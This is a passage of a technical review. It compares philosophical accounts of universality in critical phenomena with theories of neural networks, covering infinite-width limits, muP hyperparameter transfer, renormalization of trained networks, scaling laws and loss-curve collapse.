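Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, start from a problem for accounts based only on irrelevance. Before renormalization, physicists already had mean-field theory, in which neither microscopic details nor the dimension affected the exponents. The theory predicted too much universality, so physicists still had to explain why universality has limits and why they fall where they do.

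Saatsi and Reutlinger therefore locate the explanation in counterfactual dependence. They require that the explanation let us infer the behaviour and tell us how it would change if certain conditions changed. Renormalization supports three such counterfactuals. A system would be in a different class if it had a different spatial dimension, an order parameter with a different symmetry, or a sufficiently different range of interactions. A two-dimensional counterpart of xenon, for example, would have β = 1/8 instead of 0.326.

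The dimension that matters for a magnet's critical behaviour depends on how its spins are connected, so it can differ from the magnet's spatial dimension. Saatsi and Reutlinger give the example of a three-dimensional magnet made of slabs, where spins in different slabs do not interact. This magnet has the critical behaviour of a two-dimensional system.

This account fits the physics best, since to call a detail irrelevant is to answer a what-if question. For example, β would stay the same if a weak coupling between second neighbours were added. The statements about dimension also answer what-if questions, so one account covers both what matters and what does not. Batterman also wants to know why exponents depend on dimension and symmetry, so the remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. It is about whether the explanation is the dependence itself or the derivation that establishes it.

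Many philosophers consider renormalization explanations noncausal, since the dimension of space does not act on a magnet. Sullivan argues in *Universality caused* that the reasons for this classification fail. A defender of toy models can leave the question open, because a known dependence supports the same predictions whether or not it is causal.

### How far physics has explained universality

All these accounts assume that renormalization explains why different systems behave alike. In *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, Franklin argues that the field-theoretic approach to renormalization explains this universality but the real-space approach does not. The real-space approach groups spins into blocks, as Kadanoff did, while the field-theoretic approach starts from a smoothly varying order parameter, as in Wilson and Fisher's expansion around four dimensions.

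Batterman thinks this is backwards. The field-theoretic calculation starts from an energy formula that contains only even powers of the order parameter, so the up–down symmetry is built in. The formula also already omits most of the microscopic differences between materials. Someone still has to show that the formula can describe a particular material, and Batterman assigns that work to real-space methods.

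Batterman's criticism is fair, but the real-space approach has a similar gap, because its standard calculations begin with arrows on a lattice rather than with xenon atoms. Both approaches connect models to each other much more than they connect models to materials.

### Infinite systems

Philosophers also disagree about whether the explanation needs an infinite system. A system flows into a critical fixed point only if its correlation length is infinite, which requires an infinite system, but every real sample is finite. Batterman argues that the explanation needs this idealization and so cannot be reduced to the theory of the sample's atoms. Margaret Morrison draws the stronger conclusion that critical phenomena involve more than what exists according to the microscopic theory. John Norton disagrees, calling fixed points "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties".

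Saatsi and Reutlinger accept that physicists cannot explain universality without mentioning fixed points, but regard fixed points as tools. A critical exponent depends on the dimension of the system, and physicists can ask what it would be in another dimension, but they don't treat the fixed point as a further condition of the sample that could have been different. *Explaining universality* (Wu 2021) also argues that the key to the explanation need not involve infinite systems. *Universality Reduced* (Franklin 2019) holds that lower-level physics can explain why critical systems look alike at different scales, but that physicists should keep the renormalization explanation too.

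A finite example makes the idealization look less troubling. At t = 0.0001, the correlation length of an Ising-like system is roughly 300 lattice spacings. About eight rounds of coarse-graining by a factor of two reduce it to one spacing, leaving less than 1 per cent of the slowest-fading detail. Finitely many steps are therefore enough to explain why finite samples have nearly the same exponents, and the infinite limit gives the exact value they approach. Someone who defends a toy model needs to know how large the remaining error is, and can find out without settling the dispute about reduction.

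### Comparison with the ideal gas

Rodriguez compares the Ising model with two other physics models that apply to many different systems. The ideal gas relies mainly on a physical analogy, because the molecules of a thin gas are somewhat like tiny balls that rarely meet. The harmonic oscillator relies on a formal analogy, because the equation for a mass on a spring also describes an electrical circuit, although the two have no parts in common. Rodriguez argues that the explanation of critical phenomena combines both kinds of analogy, which makes it independent of any particular picture of the microscopic parts. This helps explain how physicists can move so easily between magnets and fluids. But an analogy does not show where it will fail, so it cannot replace the renormalization argument.

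*Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, a paper by Morita accepted for the 2026 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, uses the ideal gas to separate universality from emergence. The law pV = NT holds approximately for many gases, whatever their molecules are made of, so it too is universal in a broad sense. In Morita's terms, its derivation presupposes simplicity, because it starts with molecules that have no volume and do not attract each other. Renormalization instead starts with a varied collection of complicated systems and recovers simplicity by showing which of their differences fade.

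Morita concludes that universality alone implies neither emergence nor reduction. The gas law suits a reductive view because it follows directly from an already simplified microscopic model. Critical phenomena count as emergent in Morita's sense because the microscopic descriptions do not reveal the common pattern until renormalization sorts them into classes. They would not count as emergent if a physicist described them with the van der Waals equation, which also relies on strong idealizations from the start.

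The contrast is more between the derivations than between the phenomena. Physicists can also start with molecules that attract each other and show that the corrections to the ideal gas law shrink in proportion to the density. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the correction is about half a per cent. This derivation recovers simplicity for the ideal gas too. Morita's distinction is still useful for judging toy models. If several toy models agree only because their builders made the same simplifying assumption, their agreement is not evidence that the omitted details don't matter.

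### What a toy model's defender has to show

The three main positions ask for different evidence.

| Position | What the defender has to show | The Ising model and xenon |
|---|---|---|
| Batterman and Rice | The details that separate model and target do not affect the behaviour | Coarse-graining removes the lattice and the exact form of the forces |
| Lange, Povich | Model and target share the features on which the behaviour depends | Both have three dimensions, a one-component order parameter and short-range forces |
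| Saatsi and Reutlinger | How the behaviour would change if those features changed | β would be 1/8 in two dimensions, and about 0.349 with a two-component order parameter |

A shared feature is usually the easiest of these to demonstrate, but it helps little unless the defender also knows that the feature is relevant and that nothing important is missing. Manganese fluoride diluted with zinc has the same dimension, symmetry and interaction range as the pure Ising model, but different critical exponents. So Saatsi and Reutlinger's three conditions are not a complete list, although their general account can easily include a fourth.

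Physicists can establish a dependence without a theorem, by varying the amount of zinc and measuring the exponents, or by simulating the model with and without impurities. The results support the toy model over the range of conditions tested. For real materials, physicists rarely have a proof that extends this support to untested conditions, but they often have a calculation that identifies which changes could alter the exponents. The Harris criterion, for example, can show when impurities could do this, which a comparison of dimension, symmetry and range would miss.

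## Theory of neural networks: infinite-width limits and renormalization

The argument that justifies the Ising model does not carry over directly to neural networks, which have no lattice and no temperature. But as a network's layers get wider, its behaviour approaches a much simpler limit, and theorists can treat a network of ordinary width as an approximation to that limit. This approach has one well-tested practical use, choosing training settings for a large network by experimenting on a small one. A few theorists have also built a renormalization group for networks, with its own relevant and irrelevant perturbations.

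### Why wide networks become Gaussian

Before training, a network's weights are independent random numbers with mean zero. If a unit has n inputs and the variance of its weights is proportional to 1/n, its weighted total is a rescaled sum like those in the central limit theorem, so it becomes Gaussian as n grows. The same happens in the next layer, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains the limit by applying the theorem one layer at a time. In this limit, the outputs for any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, so the network is a random function called a Gaussian process. The kernel K(x, x′) describes this process completely. It is the covariance between the outputs for two inputs x and x′ over all random choices of the weights.

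The limit is a good approximation even at modest widths. A ReLU unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. In a network with one hidden layer of n such units and Gaussian weights, the excess kurtosis of the output for a given input is 15/n, or about 0.06 at a width of 256 and 0.004 at 4,096.

The infinite-width limit shows a kind of universality, because weights beyond the first layer affect it only through their variance, not the shape of their distribution. The nonlinear function and the number of layers also affect the limit, because they change the kernel. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) treats the Gaussian process as a fixed point in Wilson's sense and compares its kernel with those of finite ReLU networks. But these results are about untrained networks. Training adjusts all the weights to the same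 data, so they stop being independent, and the central limit theorem alone cannot describe the trained network.

### Lazy and rich training

How training changes a very wide network depends on how its builder scales the output. With one hidden layer, the output is

f(x) = n^(−s) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

where φ is the nonlinear function, wᵢ are the weights leading into unit i, and aᵢ is that unit's weight in the output. Suppose training has to change the output by about 1.

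With s = 1/2, each unit needs to shift by only about 1/√n, because the n shifts all push the output in the same direction and together contribute n × n^(−1/2) × n^(−1/2) = 1. In a layer of 10,000 units, the weights into each unit change by about 1 per cent. In this lazy regime, the network's features (the responses of its hidden units to the data) barely change from their random starting values. Training then reduces to linear regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, a problem theorists can solve.

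With s = 1, shifts of 1/√n would change the output by only 1/√n in total, so each unit has to shift by about 1, however wide the layer is. This is the rich regime, in which the features adapt to the data.

The same contrast appears in networks of finite width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three directions used by the smaller network. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

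Deep networks have more exponents to choose, because each layer has its own initialization and learning rate. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that every choice leads to one of these two regimes, unless the network becomes unstable or fails to learn. The regimes resemble two universality classes, except that the person training the network chooses the scaling, while a fluid's dimension and symmetry are given. A narrow network may therefore learn features while a wide copy of it, scaled differently, does not.

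The lazy regime is easier to analyse but leaves out much of what makes networks useful. Simon and colleagues note that the lazy theory often overestimates how much data a network needs. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning, which is brief further training of a trained language model, happens close to the lazy regime, so the theory may be more accurate there.

### Hyperparameter transfer

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Trying many learning rates on a very large network is too expensive, so developers would like to find the best one on a small network and reuse it.

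With the usual settings, this does not work well. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. They use the central limit theorem to explain why. Suppose we multiply a sum of n independent random numbers, each with variance 1, by a constant c, and the result works best when its standard deviation is 1. For n = 100, the best c is 0.1. Using the same c for n = 10,000 gives a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. But if we write c = a/√n and tune a, the best a is 1 for both values of n.

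The maximal update parameterization, or μP, does the same for a network. It adjusts each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to width, so that training changes every layer's features by an amount that does not depend on width. As the width grows, the network approaches the rich limit, and its best learning rate should approach a constant.

The largest test used a version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues reduced the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and tried random combinations of hyperparameters on this smaller model. The search used only 7 per cent as much compute as training the full model. They then trained the full model once with the best combination, and it reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original hyperparameters.

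The paper reports two flaws in that comparison. The rerun mistakenly used a different method of representing word positions, and it used 16-bit arithmetic while the new model used 32-bit. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from better hyperparameters, but the hyperparameters chosen on the proxy did work well in a model 168 times its size.

A smaller experiment on translation from German to English gives a cleaner comparison. With the same computing budget, Yang and colleagues could try 64 combinations of hyperparameters on a network a quarter as wide, or 5 on the full network. They repeated each search 25 times and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The median score was 35.33 when they transferred hyperparameters from the narrow network and 35.00 when they searched on the full one. Transfer was also more reliable. The lowest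 quarter of searches scored 35.27 or below with transfer, and 33.62 or below without it. When they copied hyperparameters from the narrow network without μP, training diverged.

The method does not cover hyperparameters that prevent overfitting, because these also depend on the amount of data. The best initialization scale also did not transfer well between networks of different depth. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports studies of ordinary language models with up to 10 billion parameters, but the largest models now have trillions.

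Transfer is useful only because the large network reaches a lower loss than the small one. The best learning rate therefore has to converge at a much smaller width than the loss does. In the terms used for the Ising model, the narrow network is a minimal model for the best learning rate but not for the loss. Yang and colleagues could not explain why the two quantities converge at such different widths, and called this a theoretical puzzle.

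### Why transfer works

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gives the first proof that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant, for networks without the nonlinear function. For a single training example x with d components and L trained layers, the best learning rate for the first step approaches

η = d/(L‖x‖²)

If the components of x have an average square of 1, this is 1/L, so a very wide network with four trained layers has a best learning rate of 1/4. The gap between a finite network's best learning rate and this limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the width. Hayou also proves that the best learning rate converges for later training steps. With the standard parameterization, the best learning rate for the first step goes to zero instead.

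Transfer is worthwhile only if the best hyperparameter converges fast enough as width grows. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) work out how fast in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*. Near its minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic in the hyperparameter, so an error of b in the hyperparameter raises the loss by about b². If the error shrinks with width n as n^(−q), and the gap between the network's loss and the infinite-width loss shrinks as n^(−p), transfer beats tuning the large network directly only if q is greater than p/2. They prove that this condition holds for one simple model, a network with random, frozen features where the hyperparameter is a penalty on large output weights.

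For realistic networks, they have a hypothesis and some measurements. They trained small language models of widths from 128 to 2,048 and split each training step into many directions. A few dozen directions accounted for most of the fall in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks but were less sensitive to the learning rate. The reducible part of the loss fell as n^(−0.52), a factor of about four over this range, yet the learning rate tuned at width 128 was still almost the best at 2,048.

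Ghosh and colleagues also found cases where μP does not help much. When a two-layer network learned to tell whether points lay inside a ball, the best learning rate kept drifting as the width increased. In another artificial task, the learning rate that was best up to a width of 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks. As with crossover in a nearly pure magnet, the earlier measurements were consistent and showed no sign of the change. Transfer also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It was less reliable with the newer Muon than with the widely used Adam.

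Other measurements cast doubt on the original explanation of μP. The relative change in a layer's output equals the relative change in its weights times an alignment ratio, which measures how much more closely the weight updates line up with the layer's inputs than the weights do. μP makes the relative updates smaller in wider networks, on the assumption that this ratio grows as the square root of the width. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured the ratio during language model training. It soon fell to about 1 regardless of width, and from then on wide networks need relative updates of the same size as narrow ones.

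Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can correct the mismatch. Late in training, the relative updates are proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. If the width quadruples, μP divides η by four, so λ must be multiplied by four to keep the relative updates the same. If λ is left unchanged, they halve. Kosson and colleagues found that in long enough training runs, the learning rate transferred well only with this adjustment, and concluded that μP works mainly as a gentle start to training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research in which transfer worked mostly early in training unless developers adjusted the weight decay.

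Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, identify another cause of μP's advantage. μP differs from their version of the standard parameterization in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all of the advantage came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. Both their recipes already reduced the hidden layers' learning rate with width and adjusted weight decay to match, so this result is compatible with that of Kosson and colleagues, and the embedding layer's learning rate is a further setting developers have to get right.

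The infinite-width limit thus led researchers to a method that works, but the reasons they first gave don't fully explain why. The derivation of μP, for example, holds the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity, whereas real training runs take far more steps than the network has units in a layer. For large language models, the case for hyperparameter transfer still depends mostly on measurements, as the case for the Ising model did in the mid-1960s.

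### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much of this work rests on an assumption that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that most practical networks are "noisy, finite approximations to models of infinite size". They compare a network to a numerical calculation on a grid, like those used in weather forecasting, where a finer grid takes more computation but comes closer to the exact solution. On this view, a finite network usually performs worse than its infinite counterpart, and its only advantage is that it needs less data, memory, time or computation.

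To falsify the hypothesis, someone would have to show that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide. This would be hard to show, because if a narrow network did better than a wide one by overfitting less, a defender could reply that stronger weight decay would give the wide one the same benefit. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely, let alone proved it.

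Yang and colleagues trained four-layer versions of GPT-3 under μP, with widths from 256 to 32,768 and identical hyperparameters. The wider networks matched or beat the narrower ones throughout training, except briefly near the beginning. They trained each network only once and varied only the width.

A precise version would also have to specify which infinite-network limit it uses. For example, dividing each layer's contribution by the number of layers, or by the square root of that number, can keep a very deep network stable, but the two choices lead to different limits. The result can also depend on the ratio of data to parameters as both grow. The order of limits matters for the Ising model too, but physicists know which order describes a real magnet. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more for very deep networks.

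Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports only some toy models, because it connects a network to larger networks with the same architecture and training data. Physicists needed universality to connect the Ising model to xenon because the two are so different. A researcher who replaces a language model with a simpler architecture trained on an artificial task also needs an argument that connects different systems.

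### Early comparisons with renormalization

In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab claimed that deep learning performs renormalization. They constructed an exact mapping between a form of Kadanoff's block-spin method and stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, networks in which a layer of hidden units learns the statistics of a layer of visible ones. In this mapping, each hidden layer corresponds to a coarser description of the data.

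Henry Lin and Max Tegmark disputed the mapping in 2016 and offered a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta replied that the counterexample rested on a misunderstanding of Kadanoff's method. In 2018 Satoshi Iso, Shotaro Shiba and Sumito Yokoo trained such a machine on Ising configurations from many temperatures and fed its output back into it repeatedly. The configurations moved towards the critical temperature, whereas coarse-graining moves them away from it. Ellen de Mello Koch, Robert de Mello Koch and Ling Cheng later found some correlations like those of renormalization, but also important differences.

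This debate is about how one network transforms its data from layer to layer. To justify a toy model, theorists instead need a flow that starts from two different networks, so they can check whether the networks become more alike.

### A renormalization group for trained networks

In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) construct a flow of this type. They start with a very wide, fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Training minimizes the squared error on P examples, with weight decay and random noise added at each step. After enough training, the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, as the spins in a magnet do, with a parameter κ in place of the temperature.

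#### A substitute for distance

The first thing the theory needs is a notion of scale, and the kernel provides one. We can write the network's output as a sum of modes, which are fixed patterns over the data, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of decreasing strength λₖ in the kernel. For many real datasets the strengths follow a power law,

λₖ ∝ k^(−1−α)

and the theory assumes that the squared size of each mode in the target, the function to be learned, also follows one, k^(−1−β). (These α and β are not critical exponents.) Modes with small k are broad patterns, and modes with large k are fine detail.

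At infinite width, the trained network reproduces on average a fraction

λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

of mode k in the target. It learns a mode almost completely if λₖ is much larger than κ/P and hardly at all if it is much smaller. If λₖ equals k^(−1−α), the boundary lies at

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

In one of the paper's simulations, P = 1,000, κ = 3.98 and α = 0.2, which gives k_P ≈ 100. The network learns 94 per cent of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 6 per cent of mode 1,000. Doubling the number of examples raises k_P to about 178.

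Each round of coarse-graining removes the modes with the largest k, then rescales k so that the remaining modes fill the original range. This repeats until only the learnable modes are left. Peraza Coppola and colleagues point out that earlier renormalization schemes for trained networks lacked the rescaling, which is needed to tell whether a perturbation grows or shrinks.

#### The quartic perturbation

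The Gaussian process is the fixed point of this flow. Real networks differ from it, and the simplest difference is an extra term in which the error appears to the fourth power. It can come from finite width or from a change in the loss function. In terms of the modes, it is approximately

P U [Σ (fₖ − yₖ)²]²

where fₖ and yₖ are the sizes of mode k in the output and the target, and U is the strength of the perturbation. Multiplying out the square produces a product for every pair of modes, however far apart they are in k. The second premise of the physicists' argument, locality, therefore fails here.

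As a result, the perturbation has no single scaling dimension like the y of a magnet. When coarse-graining stretches the scale by a factor of ℓ, some contributions of U scale as ℓ^(2β) and others as ℓ^(2β−1). Peraza Coppola and colleagues assign the perturbation a scaling interval, from 2β − 1 to 2β. The perturbation is strictly relevant if the whole interval is above zero and strictly irrelevant if it is all below zero. With β = 1.2, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so the perturbation is strictly relevant. With β = 0.3, the value in the simulations, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6. Because this spans zero, the interval alone does not determine whether the perturbation is relevant. The theory also has no ordinary counterpart of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, because its flow equations change with scale.

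#### Universality with more data

Leaving out a relevant perturbation is a problem for a toy model of a magnet. In a neural network, how much the omission matters depends on the amount of data. With more examples, the network can learn more modes, so coarse-graining stops earlier and a relevant perturbation grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as P increases, and both approach the Gaussian process.

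This is a form of universality, but the agreement comes slowly. From the paper's formulas for the loss, the corrections due to U shrink, relative to the Gaussian result, as

(P/κ)^(−α/(1+α)) and (P/κ)^(−β/(1+α))

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the first of these leaves about a third of the correction after a thousandfold increase in data. Irrelevant details fade much faster in the three-dimensional Ising model. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the deviations may be significant for any realistic amount of data.

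Universality seems to fail when β is negative, because the second factor then grows with P instead of shrinking. The paper confirms that the Gaussian fixed point is unstable in this case. A negative β means that fine detail makes up so much of the target that the sum of its squared modes diverges. For targets of this type, Blake Bordelon and colleagues had found that rich training changes how quickly the loss of a two-layer linear network falls over time. Feature learning seems to matter most where the theory's universality fails.

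The fourth premise in physics was that only a few perturbations are relevant, so a modeller can match them one by one. In this theory, with β = 1 + α, every perturbation is relevant unless its formula contains negative powers of k. So at a fixed amount of data, a modeller would have to match far more than the temperature and field needed for an Ising magnet.

#### Tests and scope

Peraza Coppola and colleagues checked the theory against simulations with U = 0.05. It predicted the average error in each mode better than the Gaussian process did, and its remaining differences from the simulations were mainly near k_P, which separates the modes the network learns from those it does not. They also used the theory for a form of hyperparameter transfer. Cutting the data from 1,000 examples to 500 made the errors larger, but when they changed κ and U to keep the system on the same renormalization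 trajectory, the errors in the shared modes matched those of the 1,000-example system. They describe this transfer as artificial and leave the more useful case of increasing width to future work.

The result covers fully connected networks close to the infinite-width limit, trained with noise until they reach equilibrium, on data with power-law spectra. According to the paper, a similar derivation applies to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The calculation assumes strong regularization and gives the same error on training data and on new data, so it cannot describe overfitting. Its fixed point is the lazy network with frozen features, and it treats feature learning only as a small correction. The simulations tested the theory on artificial learning problems, and neither the paper nor the work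 it cites compares the theory quantitatively with the scaling laws of real networks.

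## Observation of training: scaling laws and loss curves that coincide

A neural network's loss falls roughly as a power law as developers enlarge the network or give it more data, and researchers have measured the exponents, as they have for fluids and magnets. The loss curves of networks of different sizes can also coincide after a simple rescaling. These regularities look more like critical phenomena than any others in machine learning.

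### Neural scaling laws

A neural scaling law is an empirical power law relating a network's loss to its size, its data or the computation spent on training it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured such laws for language models in 2020. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the form that most researchers now use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. (These α and β are not critical exponents.)

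*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted 240 of Hoffmann's training runs and found E = 1.82, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. With these constants, a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 2.53. Using ten times as many of both takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 2.13. The reducible loss, the part above E, falls from 0.71 to 0.31.

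These exponents are much less certain than those of a magnet. Physicists know ν for the three-dimensional Ising model to about seven digits. An estimate of a scaling exponent depends on having the right E, just as an estimate of β for a magnet depends on having the right T_c. For six Pythia language models, Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out E changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two. Kaplan's formula did not include E, which is probably one reason its exponents were below 0.1. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size in Hoffmann's data separately, most values of the scaling exponent β lay between 0.3 and 0.6.

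Kaplan and Hoffmann also disagreed about how the best model size grows with computation. Kaplan found that it grew as the 0.73 power, and Hoffmann found that it grew roughly as the square root. Using the same two-layer transformers for both counts, Barkeshli and colleagues got an exponent of 0.74 when they left out the embedding layer's parameters and a little under 0.5 when they included them. The embedding layer makes up a smaller share of larger networks, so the two ways of counting should eventually agree. Physicists made a similar mistake with diluted magnets when they took slowly fading corrections for varying exponents.

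### Loss curves that coincide

In physics, data collapse means that curves from systems of different sizes fall on one curve after their axes are rescaled. A small Ising grid has a more rounded transition than a large one, so plots of magnetization m against temperature differ from grid to grid. But for square grids L sites wide, plots of m L^(1/8) against tL coincide near the critical point, where t is the fractional distance from the critical temperature. The plots coincide only with the right exponents, so physicists also use collapse to estimate exponents.

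Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a similar collapse in training. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, which differed only in width, on two datasets. One was CIFAR-5M, a set of small generated images that the network predicts pixel by pixel, and the other was a collection of chess games in written notation. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) to imitate an artificial function.

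Each network trained for its compute-optimal length t\*, the amount of data at which no larger or smaller network would do better with the same computation. Qiu and colleagues then plotted the normalized loss

ℓ(x) = [L(x t\*) − L₀] / [L(t\*) − L₀]

where x is the fraction of training completed and L₀ is the irreducible loss. Every curve ends at 1 by construction, but nothing in the formula makes the curves agree before that.

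At a constant learning rate, the curves for networks of different sizes differed about as much as those from repeated runs of one network with different random seeds. When the learning rate fell to zero, as is common in practice, the differences between sizes were smaller than the differences between seeds for as much as the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse.

The comparison with seed noise makes the collapse look somewhat tighter than it is. Qiu and colleagues divide each curve by the final loss of the same run. A run with a slightly high loss late in training usually also finishes slightly high, so the division cancels much of the noise, but they measure the noise between seeds without this division. As they explain, dividing by the average final loss instead would remove the advantage. Even so, any systematic difference between sizes must be small, or it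 would show up at a constant learning rate too.

#### Why the curves collapse

If the loss is a sum of two power laws, the collapse takes only a few lines to derive. In suitable units,

L − L₀ = t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where t is the number of training tokens and p the number of parameters. Training takes about 6tp arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a network twice as large gets half as many tokens. The loss is lowest when a small increase in size helps exactly as much as the matching decrease in data hurts:

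μ t^(−μ) = ν p^(−ν)

At the end of compute-optimal training, the data term is therefore always r = ν/μ times the size term. When only a fraction x of the training is complete, the data term is larger by a factor of x^(−μ), so

ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The number of parameters cancels out. For example, if μ and ν are both 0.5, then r is 1. A quarter of the way through training, x^(−μ) is 2, and every network's reducible loss is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 times its final value, whether the network has ten million parameters or ten billion.

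The cancellation requires the optimal amount of data, which in this example is proportional to p. If the data grows as p^1.2 instead, a network eight times as large gets about 50 per cent too much data, and its normalized loss at the same point drops from 1.5 to about 1.45. Qiu and colleagues saw such a downward shift in the chess experiment when they raised the data exponent from their estimated optimum of 1.02 to 1.2.

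Subtracting the wrong irreducible loss also prevented collapse, as did using the same learning rate for perceptrons of every width instead of the rates μP prescribes. At small widths, the shared rate gave nearly the same final losses as μP, so the problem was visible only in the shape of the curves.

A falling learning rate bends the curves away from the two-power-law formula. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a lower learning rate reduces the loss in proportion to the noise in the gradients. With a single fitted constant, the model predicted the curves on CIFAR-5M for several schedules, network sizes and training lengths. The ratio of gradient noise to reducible loss depended almost entirely on the fraction of training completed, so a given schedule bends every network's curve in nearly the same way.

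The derivation works for any positive μ and ν. Collapse is therefore evidence that networks of different sizes share their exponents, but it does not explain the exponents' values or suggest that another dataset would have the same ones. Qiu and colleagues found different curves for different datasets, architectures and schedules. They compare this with the Ising model, where changing the lattice can also change the curve. However, Ising models on different two-dimensional lattices share their exponents, and these experiments provide no comparable result.

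#### Larger language models

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, changing width, depth, batch size and weight decay together. The curves collapsed onto a single curve when models of different sizes had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter, and the same fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates. In Meta's Llama-2 family, the last two vary between model sizes, and the curves do not collapse. When a 1.8-billion-parameter model was being trained, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the loss began to rise.

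Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by dividing by the final loss without subtracting anything first, whereas Qiu's derivation requires subtracting the irreducible loss. Skipping the subtraction also makes the test easier to pass. With the constants fitted to Hoffmann's data and 20 tokens per parameter, the unsubtracted curves a quarter of the way through training would be at 1.09 for a billion parameters and 1.05 for ten billion. They would look fairly close even though they do not collapse. The approach is useful for finding faults, but close agreement between unsubtracted curves is weaker evidence for a common scaling limit.

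### A solvable model of the exponents

In a 2026 review of the field, Simon and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knows why loss falls as a power law or what determines the exponent. The data, the architecture and the optimizer may all contribute. Several toy models provide partial explanations.

The simplest of these toy models is ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features to P examples and penalizes large weights. With few examples, chance correlations between the features distort the fit. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, show that, on average, this noise acts like a stronger penalty. The true statistics of the data can then replace the random sample, provided the penalty is raised to a larger value, κ. They call this renormalization, although it replaces one parameter with an effective value,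 without the repeated coarse-graining of Wilson's method.

As in the theory of wide networks, the regression learns a fraction λₖ/(λₖ + κ) of mode k, where λₖ is the mode's strength. Even without an explicit penalty, κ is positive when there are more modes than examples, and its value makes these fractions add up to P, the number of examples. If the strengths follow a power law, the regression learns roughly the first P modes and misses the rest. If the squared size of mode k in the target falls as k^(−1.5), the squared sizes beyond mode P add up to something proportional to P^(−0.5), so the loss has an exponent of 0.5. If they fall as k^(−1.2), the exponent is only 0.2.

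The model also has an exponent that hardly depends on the data. When the number of examples limits performance, the remaining gap to an infinitely large model shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the model's size. When size is the limit, adding data has a similar effect. Atanasov and colleagues call this exponent trivial. It resembles universality more than the other exponents do, but it describes the effect of adding the resource that isn't limiting performance.

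*A toy model to understand how AI learns* (2026), a news item from the Pehlevan Group, presents the work as a toy model. The model's features are fixed, like those of a network in the lazy regime, so it cannot show how learning new features would change the exponents.

### Superposition

In another toy model, the exponent comes from geometry. A layer with m units can represent m features in directions at right angles to one another, or many more if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement researchers call superposition. Overlap causes errors because activating one feature also slightly activates others.

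Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted a model that Anthropic published in 2022. Each data point x lists the strengths of n features, most of them zero. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Row i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, b is a list of constants, and the loss is the squared difference between y and x. Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how many features the network represents.

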